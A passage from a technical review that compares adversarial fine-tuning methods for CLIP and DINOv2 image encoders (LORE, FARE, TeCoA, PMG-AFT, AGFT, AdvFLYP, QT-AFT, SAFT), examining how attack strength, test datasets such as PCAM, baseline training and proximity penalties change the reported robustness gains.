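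The largest leads come from settings that few people would choose. Compared with LORE trained at 4/255, LORE trained at 10/255 is no better under a 4/255 attack and nine points worse on clean images. Training at 8/255 adds 1.7 points under the 4/255 attack but is also nine points worse on clean images. Under an 8/255 attack, the best LORE encoder averages 12.3%, and PCAM alone contributes nearly four of those points.

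At the more useful budget of 4/255, LORE's gain over FARE is uneven. Clean accuracy rose from 55.9% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.8% to 49.6% on CIFAR-100, and these two datasets account for over two fifths of the average improvement. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on aircraft and 3.6 points on flower species. At 1/255, LORE was slightly worse than FARE on clean images of cars, aircraft and flowers.

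In their abstract, Khodabandeh and colleagues describe LORE as having "minimal degradation in clean data accuracy". That is fair at 1/255, where LORE loses 3.5 points relative to CLIP, but at 4/255 it loses 13.8 points.

The group also ran Square Attack, which tries random changes and watches the model's scores without computing gradients. Against changes of size 4/255, the encoders trained at that size kept 33.5% accuracy with LORE and 30.0% with FARE. The table's caption calls these averages over the 13 datasets, but the clean figures beside them are the ones for ImageNet, which suggests these are ImageNet results too. APGD, which does use gradients, left much less accuracy on ImageNet at the same size (17.8% with LORE and 10.7% with FARE), so LORE's robustness does not seem to come from gradients that mislead the attacker.

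### Other encoders

Khodabandeh and colleagues repeated the comparison with other designs, testing on images from the training classes. They trained and tested the CLIP-style encoders on ImageNet-100. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so they kept a fixed classification layer on top of it and used all of ImageNet. They trained all encoders in the table at 8/255.

| Encoder | Clean, FARE | Clean, LORE | 4/255, FARE | 4/255, LORE |
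|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 26.5% | 70.5% | 10.3% | 37.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on the public LAION data | 17.0% | 28.2% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 61.6% | 72.2% | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 55.1% | 75.1% | 30.0% | 36.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 69.4% | 80.5% | 44.1% | 48.5% |

The first row is the paper's most dramatic result. At 4/255, the same ViT-B/16 fell only to 58.1% with FARE, compared with 71.5% with LORE, so FARE's training broke down somewhere between the two budgets.

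An explicit limit on drift doesn't always prevent a collapse. On the LAION model, LORE kept its clean accuracy at 68.4% at 4/255 but lost most of it at 8/255 with ρ set to 0.15. Either the multipliers failed to enforce the limit or a drift within the limit was enough to ruin the classifier, and the geometry above allows both explanations. The ConvNeXt-B results need some caution because the source lists higher accuracy for both methods at 8/255 than at 4/255. This is impossible for a sound attack, since the larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows.

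Results on DINOv2 suggest that the instability is not specific to CLIP. With DINOv2 ViT-S/14 at 4/255, LORE raised clean accuracy from 69.2% to 77.3%, but it was slightly less accurate than FARE under attacks of 2/255 (50.0% against 51.2%) and 4/255 (30.3% against 30.7%).

The group set the limit ρ to 0.01 for CIFAR-10, 0.05 for the small DINOv2, and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the other runs, with 0.2 for ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet at 6/255 and above. A value of ρ is easier to interpret than a value of λ, but it still has to be chosen for each case.

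### Corrupted images

Non-adversarial corruptions such as blur, fog and heavy compression also take the encoder away from the clean photographs it learned from. ImageNet-C applies these kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images. With ViT-B/32 trained at 2/255, FARE lost a good deal of accuracy under corruption and LORE lost less. On JPEG compression, LORE beat the original CLIP, perhaps because compression, like an attack within a small budget, makes slight changes all over the image. Encoders trained at 4/255 and 8/255 did worse than those trained at 2/255, but LORE still did better than FARE.

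Khodabandeh and colleagues also added random noise of increasing strength. LORE trained at 4/255 stayed ahead of FARE up to a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0–255 pixel scale, beyond which the two performed equally badly.

At least part of this lead comes from LORE's higher accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, where it was ahead by 2.8 points for the encoders trained at 2/255 and by 7.5 for those trained at 4/255. To show that LORE itself resists corruption better, one would have to compare the share of clean accuracy that each encoder keeps. ImageNet-C also uses ImageNet's own classes, so results on it are weak evidence about abilities that fine-tuning on ImageNet erased.

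The group also used GPT-4 to write 150 sentence patterns for class names and computed the average similarity between clean images and the matching sentences. Both FARE and LORE raised this similarity above CLIP's level, LORE by more. A perfect copy of CLIP would have left it unchanged, so some of the drift within the limit seems useful. However, higher similarity to the right text helps a classifier only if similarity to the wrong texts rises less.

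### Five updates per batch

LORE and FARE trained for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate, but LORE updates the encoder five times for each attacked batch, while FARE's standard recipe updates it once. LORE's advantage could therefore come from its limit on drift, from the extra updates, or from both.

Khodabandeh and colleagues found that increasing K, the number of updates per batch in LORE, from one to three or five improved both clean and robust accuracy, so they settled on five. They give no results for FARE or the fixed penalty with five updates per batch. The closest test is the sweep over ρ. When the limit was so loose that it hardly constrained training, clean accuracy was still about 70%, which suggests that the repeated updates and the multipliers' early values help stabilise training.

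The extra updates probably matter most when there are few updates overall. LORE's settings list 448 images per GPU, and its experiments ran on eight GPUs. If every update used all eight, one update covered 3,584 images, and three passes through ImageNet gave FARE about 1,070 updates at 4/255, while LORE had about 5,360. Schlarmann's group used much smaller batches and made about 20,000 updates at the same peak learning rate. They raised the rate gradually to that peak, but LORE's settings don't list a warmup, and starting at the full rate could well make an early drop worse.

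Schlarmann's group had trained FARE on ViT-B/32 at 4/255 as well, so the two sets of results can stand side by side:

| Encoder, trained at 4/255 | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, as trained for the LORE comparison | 44.7% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| FARE, as trained by Schlarmann's group | 48.6% | 33.7% | 21.9% |
| LORE | 50.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |

Against the longer-trained FARE, LORE's lead shrinks from 5.5 to 1.6 points on clean images, from 4.9 to 1.3 under the weaker attack, and from 4.3 to 0.6 under the stronger one. Small differences between the two laboratories' test set-ups could shift these figures by a few tenths of a point. Still, most of the published gain at 4/255 seems to come from comparing LORE with a FARE model that had not finished training. No comparison with a longer-trained FARE exists at 8/255 or 10/255, where FARE's collapse is much deeper and extra updates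 may not undo it.

Training time gives another view, because it charges LORE for its additional work. Counting one pass forwards and backwards through the encoder as a unit, FARE needs ten units for the attack and one for the update. LORE needs ten for the attack and two for each of its five updates, one for the attacked image and one for the clean one. That makes 20 units against 11, although the group found that a larger K lengthened an iteration only slightly. They measured the minutes that each method took on four graphics cards to reach a given robust accuracy at 2/255:

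| Encoder and training data | 20% robust, FARE | 20% robust, LORE | 30% robust, FARE | 30% robust, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | 38 | 17 | 64 | 23 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | 115 | 84 | 165 | 148 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 86 | 68 | not reached | 185 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-100 | 26 | 57 | 34 | 60 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14, ImageNet | 43 | 71 | 100 | 124 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, ImageNet | 28 | 32 | 43 | 42 |

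LORE reached a given robust accuracy faster than FARE on the CLIP transformers, nearly three times as fast in one case and about 10% faster in another. On ConvNeXt-B it took almost twice as long as FARE to reach 30%, and on DINOv2 it was slower or level until the smaller model approached 35%, which LORE reached in 126 minutes and FARE in 181. LORE's clearest advantage is in clean accuracy, which these times don't measure. A comparison with FARE, given five updates per batch, a learning-rate warm-up and the same training time, would show how much of that advantage comes from the explicit limit on drift.

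## How attacks, datasets and baselines change the measured gain

LORE's clean-accuracy lead over FARE at 4/255 shrank by more than two thirds once FARE had more training. The choice of attack and test datasets can matter just as much, and often changes a score by more than the gap between two methods.

### What a weak attack misses

Running an attack on undefended CLIP is a simple way to check how strong the attack is, because a strong one makes the model misclassify nearly every image. All the tests below attacked the ViT-B/32 model at 1/255.

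| Test | Datasets | Accuracy of undefended CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 10 PGD steps | 16 | 17.38% |
| Cui and colleagues, 20 PGD steps | 15 | 6.24% |
| Xing and colleagues, 10 PGD steps | 14 | 3.06% |
| Wang and colleagues, AutoAttack | 16 | 1.74% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues, two APGD attacks of 100 steps | 13 | 0.3% |
| Xing and colleagues, AutoAttack | 14 | 0.05% |

Two of these groups ran ten PGD steps at the same budget of 1/255, yet they measured 42.18% and 0.77% on CIFAR-10. "PGD-10 at 1/255" doesn't fully specify a test, because the step size, the starting point and the size at which images are attacked also matter, and papers don't always report them.

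Undefended CLIP gets nearly all of its 17.38% robust accuracy because the attack failed to find adversarial images that exist. In the PGD test by Wang's group, undefended CLIP even scored higher on CIFAR-10 (42.18%) than TeCoA (40.82%).

In the same paper, AutoAttack cut TeCoA's average from 26.96% to 10.33% and PMG-AFT's from 31.95% to 17.91%. PMG-AFT's lead grew from 5.0 to 7.6 points, so the weak attack understated the gain here. TeCoA loses far less in later papers, dropping 1.6 points from PGD to AutoAttack in tests by Xing's group and 1.5 in tests by Cui's group. Yu's group, who also trained on TinyImageNet, measured 26.55% for TeCoA under AutoAttack. Neither their paper nor the one that reported 10.33% explains the 16-point difference, so it isn't safe to compare AutoAttack scores across papers.

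A weak attack overstates a defence's robustness when fine-tuning makes the attack's gradients less useful without removing the adversarial images. Large steps can weaken an attack. Cui and colleagues tested with steps of 1/255 under a budget of 1/255, so each step moved a pixel value by the entire budget and the attack could try only a few changes to each value. APGD halves its steps when the loss stops rising, which lets it search more finely.

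The other weak point is the loss that the attack raises. Cross-entropy pushes an image away from its correct text and towards a probability-weighted average of the other texts. If those probabilities are spread over many classes, much of the budget goes into moving towards classes the model is unlikely to predict. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack targets only the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival. AutoAttack's second APGD attack uses a similar loss, DLR, which also divides by another gap so that rescaling all the similarities has no effect.

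AGFT is a good example because its softened training target gives the encoder low confidence, averaging 24% on clean images against 54% for TeCoA. Replacing PGD with C&W at 1/255 lowered AGFT's robust accuracy by 3.5 points, from 46.57% to 43.06%, but lowered TeCoA, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR by only 0.6 to 1.1 points. Its lead over PMG-AFT fell from 4.9 to 2.5 points. At 4/255, AGFT's published PGD lead over TGA-ZSR, the closest competitor, was 3.8 points. Under APGD, a better attack, the lead fell to 1.4 points, though AGFT still came first.

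Papers also use the name "AutoAttack" for different tests. The full set has four attacks, but Cui and colleagues ran only the two APGD attacks and labelled the result AutoAttack. Schlarmann's group ran the same pair but described them as the first two attacks of the set. Schlarmann's group used the targeted form of DLR, which aims at chosen wrong classes one at a time, and noted that Mao's group had used the weaker untargeted form.

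TGA-ZSR shows how far apart the answers can be:

| TGA-ZSR at 1/255, tested by | PGD | AutoAttack or its APGD part |
|---|---|---|
| Yu's group | 42.09% | 30.86% |
| Cui and colleagues | 40.84% | 39.90% |
| Xing and colleagues | 37.93% | 0.07% |

The 0.07% is as low as undefended CLIP's. The two attacks that Cui's group left out probably don't explain the difference, since the full set lowered TeCoA and PMG-AFT by less than two points in Xing's tests. The two groups trained TGA-ZSR at different learning rates, so perhaps only one of the encoders has gradients that mislead PGD. An error in one of the evaluations would explain the numbers equally well. Running the full AutoAttack on both encoders would settle the question, and until then TGA-ZSR's rank is unknown.

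### What the averages hide

PCAM has two equal classes of tissue patches, so an encoder that always gives the same label scores 50% with or without an attack. The FARE and LORE encoders that Khodabandeh's group trained at 4/255 come close to this, with 50.0% on clean patches and 50.2% under attack at 1/255. Accuracy under attack can slightly exceed clean accuracy when the two are measured on different images. Schlarmann's group, for example, measured clean accuracy on the full dataset and robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

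PCAM also gets an easier test than the other datasets, because Schlarmann et al. ran only one of their two attacks on it. The other attack uses the DLR loss, which needs more than two classes.

The table recomputes the averages that Khodabandeh and colleagues reported for ViT-B/32 under attack at 4/255, with and without PCAM.

| Training budget | FARE, 13 datasets | FARE, without PCAM | LORE, 13 datasets | LORE, without PCAM |
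|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9.4% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| 4/255 | 18.2% | 15.9% | 22.5% | 20.3% |

Both methods lose more than two points at the larger training budget, and LORE's lead stays at just over four points. But the apparent benefit of training at 4/255 instead of 2/255 shrinks by about a fifth for FARE and an eighth for LORE, because training at 4/255 had pushed predictions on PCAM towards a constant answer and raised the attacked score on that dataset.

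The choice of datasets changes the ranking in the AGFT comparison. The average includes PCAM and ImageNet, and the models were trained on ImageNet. The table below shows the recomputed average for encoders attacked with 20 PGD steps at 1/255. It includes GLADIATOR, a 2025 method that adds noise to the features during training and encourages them to use more dimensions. Cui and colleagues copied the GLADIATOR figures from its own paper because they could not get its code.

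| Method | All 15 datasets | Without PCAM | Without PCAM and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 38.51% | 40.23% | 40.14% |
| TGA-ZSR | 40.84% | 41.54% | 40.68% |
| PMG-AFT | 41.66% | 43.28% | 43.91% |
| GLADIATOR | 43.46% | 43.76% | 43.70% |
| AGFT | 46.57% | 47.48% | 47.67% |

Without ImageNet and PCAM, GLADIATOR's 1.8-point lead over PMG-AFT becomes a 0.2-point deficit, while AGFT's rank does not change. TGA-ZSR's lead over TeCoA falls from 2.3 points to 0.5, because most of it came from ImageNet (52.80% against 41.29%) and PCAM (30.95% against 14.42%). PCAM also has a large effect on the larger ViT-B/16, where PMG-AFT beat TeCoA by 5.0 points on average but by only 3.3 without PCAM, on which it scored 48.44% against TeCoA's 19.43%.

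Small test sets also make the measured gain less certain. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, every attacked accuracy that Wang and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/512 (42.18% is 216 images out of 512, and 66.99% is 343). They probably tested on 512 images per dataset, although CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. An accuracy of 40% measured on 512 images has a standard error of about 2.2 points. PMG-AFT's average lead of five points over 16 datasets is still reliable, because errors on single datasets largely cancel, but a gap of a point or two on one dataset is weak evidence that one method is better.

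Schlarmann's group averaged over 13 datasets with 1,000 images each, which gives a standard error of just under 0.4 points. FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255 was therefore barely larger than the noise, even with PCAM included.

Image size also makes a difference. Wang's group enlarged all images to 224 by 224 pixels, so the attacker could change 150,528 values. Schlarmann's group attacked CIFAR images at their original 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves 3,072 values. Enlarging these images afterwards for CLIP turns the attacker's changes into coarse patches, and the attack is weaker for the same ε. Schlarmann's group also attacked STL-10 at its original size. That dataset and the two CIFAR datasets are three of the 13 they used.

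### How well the baseline was trained

Schlarmann's group retrained TeCoA on ViT-B/32 at 1/255 for two epochs with ten PGD steps, and compared the result with the checkpoint that Mao's group had released after training for ten epochs with two steps. The retraining took fewer passes through the network per image (22 against 30).

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 1/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
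|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, released checkpoint | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% | 9.8% |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% | 9.6% |
| FARE | 62.1% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 38.0% | 2.9% |

The new recipe alone raised TeCoA's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 15.7 points. FARE's clean accuracy there is 7.5 points higher than the released TeCoA checkpoint's but 8.2 points lower than the retrained one's. Retraining made less difference on the zero-shot datasets, where FARE's lead in clean accuracy fell from 10.2 to 7.4 points and TeCoA's robustness hardly changed.

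PMG-AFT is just as sensitive to its learning rate. Its original rate, 0.00005, was chosen for TinyImageNet. Cui and colleagues tried five rates on ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose from 53.87% at the original rate to 59.77% at one tenth of that rate, while robust accuracy stayed between 40.86% and 42.08%. They reported PMG-AFT at a rate of 0.00001, with 59.23% clean accuracy. TeCoA's clean accuracy was 56.93%, about three points above PMG-AFT at the original rate and two points below it at the tuned rate. Cui and colleagues deserve credit for tuning a competing method, but their table shows averages over the test datasets, so the choice of rate is partly fitted to those datasets.

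Tuning at one perturbation budget may not carry over to another. At 4/255, PMG-AFT reached 34.58% clean accuracy and 6.69% accuracy under PGD in the same paper, compared with 38.20% and 14.84% for TeCoA. In the TinyImageNet experiments by Wang's group, however, PMG-AFT had higher robust accuracy than TeCoA at that budget.

The training loss and data also affect how useful a penalty looks. Xing and colleagues tested two penalties, PMG-AFT's pair of KL terms and AdvFLYP's distance penalty on unit-length embeddings. They added both to TeCoA on ImageNet and to their own AdvFLYP loss on captioned web images. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

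| Penalty added | To TeCoA, on ImageNet | To AdvFLYP, on web pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.35 / 32.17 | 54.27 / 34.94 |
| KL | 54.25 / 33.89 | 53.86 / 37.40 |
| Distance | 52.31 / 32.94 | 57.50 / 35.01 |
| Both | 54.22 / 33.88 | 55.84 / 37.74 |

On TeCoA, the KL penalty gives better robustness and clean accuracy than the distance penalty, and adding the distance penalty to it brings no further gain. On AdvFLYP, the KL penalty improves only robustness, while the distance penalty mainly improves clean accuracy. Xing's group attributes the difference to AdvFLYP's noisy web images, whose embeddings are more distorted under attack. They did not tune the penalty weights, so a different weight could change the results for either loss.

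### The same methods in three papers from 2026

The next table collects reruns of ViT-B/32 encoders from the AGFT and AdvFLYP papers and from the later TRAG paper by Cui's group. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. The groups trained and attacked at the same budget. All encoders were trained on ImageNet except AdvFLYP, which used one million web pairs.

| | Cui and colleagues (AGFT) | Cui and colleagues (AGFT) | Xing and colleagues (AdvFLYP) | Cui's group (TRAG) |
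|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1/255 | 4/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 |
| Attack | two APGD | two APGD | AutoAttack | two APGD |
| Test datasets | 15 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| TeCoA | 56.93 / 37.01 | 38.20 / 13.22 | 51.35 / 32.17 | 49.20 / 26.33 |
| FARE | – | – | 59.45 / 20.97 | 57.09 / 29.34 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.23 / 40.09 | 34.58 / 5.18 | 54.25 / 33.89 | 54.08 / 31.99 |
| TGA-ZSR | 55.07 / 39.90 | 41.73 / 19.82 | 53.28 / 0.07 | 52.57 / 29.32 |
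| AGFT | 61.35 / 42.81 | 49.47 / 21.25 | – | 56.35 / 33.60 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | – | – | 55.84 / 37.74 | – |
| TRAG | – | – | – | 59.60 / 35.09 |

FARE's advantage on clean images is the most stable result. FARE beats TeCoA by 8.1 points in one paper and 7.9 in the other, and it beats PMG-AFT in both. PMG-AFT is more robust than FARE in both papers, but the gap is 13 points in one and under three in the other.

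Whether FARE is more robust than TeCoA depends on who trains them. FARE trails TeCoA by 11 points in the runs by Xing's group and leads by 3 points in the TRAG paper. Schlarmann's group found them equally robust at 1/255.

PMG-AFT beats TeCoA on both measures at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. Its lead in robust accuracy ranges from 1.7 to 5.7 points, but it shrinks when the attack is stronger than the one used in training. For encoders trained at 1/255, Cui and colleagues measured a lead of 3.2 points under PGD at 1/255 and 0.4 at 4/255. Under AutoAttack, Xing's group found that PMG-AFT led by 1.7 points at 1/255 and 0.4 at 2/255, but trailed by 0.2 at 4/255.

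In every column, the paper's own encoder is the most robust. AGFT also beats TeCoA and PMG-AFT in the TRAG paper, but the same group ran both comparisons. AdvFLYP's lead comes mostly from its training data. When Xing's group applied AdvFLYP's contrastive loss to ImageNet photographs and class texts, without penalties, robust accuracy was 31.23%, slightly below TeCoA's 32.17%. The AGFT and AdvFLYP papers don't include LORE as a baseline, so neither tests its lead over FARE.

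## Objections to the proximity penalty and methods that work without one

Every proximity penalty pulls the encoder towards a pretrained model with no adversarial robustness. CLIP's ViT-L/14 classifies 0.0% of attacked images correctly at 2/255, so staying close to it may limit the robustness that fine-tuning can reach. Some researchers also blame the damage from fine-tuning on its narrow labels, which the penalty does not address, and others leave the encoder's weights unchanged.

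### A fragile reference

The objection that the penalty can pass on the reference encoder's errors is strongest against PMG-AFT, whose reference encoder receives the adversarially altered image and often misclassifies it. FARE, LORE and AGFT give the reference encoder only the clean image, so its errors under attack never enter the target, and CLIP classifies most clean photographs correctly.

A clean reference conflicts with robustness only if two clean images are so close together that one altered image is within the budget of both. If their reference embeddings are 10 apart, the altered image's embedding must be at least 5 from one of them, which leaves a squared loss of at least 25. At 4/255, such a conflict would require two photographs that differ by at most 8/255 in every pixel value, and photographs of different things differ by far more. The targets therefore allow an encoder that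 gives each photograph CLIP's embedding and keeps that embedding under every alteration within the budget. Its robust accuracy would equal CLIP's clean accuracy, which is 73.1% over 13 datasets for ViT-L/14, whereas FARE reaches 32.4% at 4/255.

Even if a robust encoder can in principle stay close to CLIP, it may be hard to train. The tightest drift limits in the LORE experiments cut robust accuracy below 10%. One likely reason is that CLIP's clean embeddings depend on fine detail that an attack can alter. Nie and colleagues compared the first attention block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 photographs. The cosine similarity averaged 0.37 in CLIP and 0.95 in FARE, so the output of FARE's first block changes little with its input. An encoder that discards this detail can only roughly match CLIP's embeddings.

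In the web-trained encoders of Xing and colleagues, the effect of the penalties varied with the strength of the attack. Adding both penalties raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.8 points at 1/255 and by 1.3 points at 2/255, but lowered it by 0.2 points at 4/255. The encoders were trained at 1/255, so the 4/255 test is far outside the training conditions, and only about 4% of images are still classified correctly under it.

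#### A reference with a different architecture

In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) kept the altered image as the reference input but changed the reference encoder. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 using targets from ViT-B/16, another undefended CLIP model. Attacks built against one architecture are much less effective against another. At budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, other CLIP models kept at least three quarters of their clean accuracy on images made to fool ViT-B/32. The paper calls this proxy robustness, although ViT-B/16 is just as fragile when attacked using its own weights.

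The penalty is the KL divergence between the two encoders' predictions for the altered image, with the fine-tuned prediction first. The group trained on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and averaged over 16 datasets under ten PGD steps:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | 55.18% | 29.95% |
| With the ViT-B/16 reference | 52.31% | 38.06% |
| With a gentle warm-up stage as well | 57.75% | 35.16% |

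These results fit the objection, since a reference that the attack does not fool gives eight more points of robustness. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the full method keeps 11.43% robust accuracy and the group's own run of PMG-AFT keeps 5.58%. But Wang's group had measured 17.91% for PMG-AFT in what looks like the same test, and undefended CLIP scored 1.74% both times. The new reference brings no gain over that 17.91%.

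Fu and colleagues also tried a reference that had itself been adversarially fine-tuned. On nine of the ten datasets they list, the resulting encoder was 4 to 27 points less robust than one trained with the undefended reference. It was more robust only on the tenth, apparently the training dataset. The adversarially fine-tuned reference had lost much of CLIP's broad knowledge, and the encoder trained to stay close to it lost that knowledge too. A reference's lack of broad knowledge therefore seems to be a bigger problem than its lack of robustness.

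The group's theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. It bounds the fine-tuned encoder's error by adding up divergences, which assumes that KL divergence obeys the triangle inequality, but it does not. For example, the divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) is 0.51, while the divergences from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75) and from there to (0.1, 0.9) are only 0.14 and 0.09.

The adaptive attack uses gradients from both encoders, and the fine-tuned encoder scores 42.48% against it, higher than against the ordinary attack. Only the fine-tuned encoder is used at test time, so adding the other encoder's gradients just weakens the attack.

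### Holding the weights close instead

A constraint can also act on the weights. Interpolation is the simplest version. It averages the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁,

$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_1,$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1, and needs no reference encoder during training.

Fu's group interpolate weights during training. They start with a warm-up stage that uses a low learning rate and takes its targets from ViT-B/16's predictions for clean images. During warm-up they keep a running average of the weights, starting from the original CLIP. The main stage uses a learning rate a thousand times higher, and at the start of each epoch they reset the weights to the midpoint between their current values and the warm-up average. If each epoch moves the weights by a distance $d$, the starting points never get further than $d$ from the warm-up average, because each reset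 halves the accumulated distance. Compared with the ViT-B/16 reference alone, warm-up and resets together raised clean accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points, the same kind of trade-off that an output penalty produces. An epoch takes 1,486 seconds, against 1,817 for PMG-AFT and 1,112 for TeCoA.

Mixout, which Lee, Cho and Kang proposed in 2019 for language models, uses random noise to keep weights close to their original values. At each training step it replaces each weight by its original value with probability $p$, then rescales the result so that its average equals the current weight. If a weight started at 2.0 and is now 2.6, then with $p$ = 0.5 the network uses either 2.0 or 3.2, which average 2.6. The noise has a variance of 0.36, the squared distance from the original value. In a linear model with squared error, this noise increases the expected loss in proportion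 to that squared distance, so mixout acts like an L2 penalty on the distance from the original weights.

A single limit on the whole weight vector treats all layers alike, but some layers affect the output more than others. In a network of two linear layers, $W_2W_1x$, changing $W_1$ by Δ changes the output by $W_2\Delta x$, so the same Δ has a larger effect when $W_2$ is large. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (Li and Zhang, 2021) therefore limits how far each layer can move separately. The paper supports this with a generalisation bound that grows with those distances and also depends on how much the loss changes when noise is added to the weights.

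The bound applies to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where robustness means tolerance of wrong labels, so it doesn't cover adversarial attacks or unfamiliar datasets. Weight distance is also a poor guide to how far CLIP's embeddings have moved.

### What stability means in learning theory

In learning theory, a training method is stable if the finished model depends little on any single training example, whereas "stable" has so far meant that accuracy does not collapse during training. A method is β-stable if swapping any one of its $n$ training images for another changes the loss on every possible test image by at most β. The expected gap between test loss and training loss is then also at most β.

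A weight penalty can guarantee this in simple cases. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights with slope at most $G$, and training minimises the average loss plus $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$. A standard result then gives

$$\beta\le\frac{2G^2}{\lambda n}.$$

With $G$ = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 images, β is 0.02. Doubling λ halves β, because a stronger pull towards a fixed point gives each image less influence. The loss of a deep encoder is not convex in its weights, so the formula explains why closeness can help but does not give a value of β for CLIP.

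Stability in the learning-theory sense does not imply stability in the other sense. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding after every run would be perfectly stable in the learning-theory sense but useless. FARE's early loss of accuracy at large budgets could likewise be the same whichever images were in the training set. The guarantee, like the generalisation bound for LORE, does not cover unfamiliar kinds of images.

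Fu, So and Collier (2023), in *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model*, study a related problem in language models, where repeated runs with the same settings can perform very differently. They prove stability bounds for fine-tuning the whole model and only its last layer, and use them to explain why some remedies work. LORE's evidence is about the course of training, and such bounds would neither confirm nor contradict it.

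### A narrow training signal

Xing's group attribute the damage to the fine-tuning task. CLIP learned from varied web images, each with its own text, whereas TeCoA trains it on 1,000 class names. To test this explanation without adversarial images, they fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on 100,000 web image–text pairs and, separately, on 100,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. The original CLIP averaged 62.03% over 14 datasets, compared with 62.14% after training on the web pairs and 60.46% after training on ImageNet, although the ImageNet version gained more than seven points on ImageNet itself. The training data therefore matter even without an attack, but the 1.6-point loss is much smaller than the 10.7 points that TeCoA loses in the same group's tests.

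Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a contrastive loss that compares every image with every text in the batch, so PGD optimises all the perturbations jointly. Batches of fewer than 256 pairs gave poor results, while batches of 512 and 1,024 improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. The researchers think joint attacks on larger batches are harder to optimise and therefore weaker. Updating the text encoder as well lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.74% to 33.89% and clean accuracy by two points.

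Most of the benefit seems to come from the texts rather than the photographs. Training with the same loss and penalties on ImageNet images captioned by a vision-language model gave 36.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 37.74% from web pairs and above PMG-AFT's 33.89%. Web data didn't prevent the worst forgetting. AdvFLYP with penalties scored 24.43% on clean EuroSAT images, below FARE's 28.74%.

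#### Captions in QT-AFT

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) introduces QT-AFT, which uses captions to guide both the attack and the training. A vision-language model describes each ImageNet photograph in about 50 words. The loss keeps FARE's full proximity penalty, the squared L2 distance to CLIP's embedding of the clean image, and adds ten times a contrastive loss on the captions. PGD perturbs the images to increase this whole sum.

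The group measured how different attacks change CLIP's embeddings of 10,000 images. Clean images have an average similarity of 0.285 to their class text and 0.313 to their captions. TeCoA's attack lowers these to 0.120 and 0.203, which leaves much of the caption's meaning intact. FARE's attack lowers them to 0.170 and 0.157, and QT-AFT's to 0.171 and 0.091. An encoder trained on QT-AFT's images therefore has to recover the details in the caption, not just the name of the object.

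In experiments with ViT-B/16 trained at a perturbation radius of 4/255, averaged over 16 datasets, adding class labels to FARE's loss raised robust accuracy from 22.4% to 23.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 50.3% to 49.7%. Adding captions raised both, to 25.8% robust and 51.6% clean. Shuffling the words of each caption lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points. Deleting everything but the nouns lowered it by only 0.2, which is within the noise of a test on 1,000 images per dataset.

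On ViT-L/14, QT-AFT has lower average accuracy under attack than FARE, 24.66% against 25.53%, because of one dataset, PCAM. FARE scores 48.0% on PCAM with and without an attack, as a model that gave every image the same answer would, while QT-AFT scores 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT averages 24.3% and FARE 23.5%.

#### Several descriptions in SAFT

Attack images can also be too specific to the caption they were made against. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked photographs from six animal classes to lower their similarity to "A photo of a" plus the class name. The attack lowered similarity to descriptions of the animals written by a language model for only 64.8% of the images, and for 28.6% when the score also compared separate patches of the image with the descriptions.

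SAFT, a method from Zhang's group, collects descriptions of each class from a language model and filters out those that don't fit by keeping the five closest to the class name in CLIP's text space. It then uses PGD to lower the average similarity to all five. SAFT builds on the TGA-ZSR loss, so it still penalises changes to CLIP's attention maps.

The next table compares each method with two penalty-based methods from the same paper. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. The rows come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

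| Method | Proximity term | Attack | Result | FARE | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFLYP, basic | none | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 54.27 / 34.94 | 59.45 / 20.97 | 54.25 / 33.89 |
| QT-AFT | squared L2 on embeddings | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 51.6 / 25.8 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 43.1 / 23.6 |
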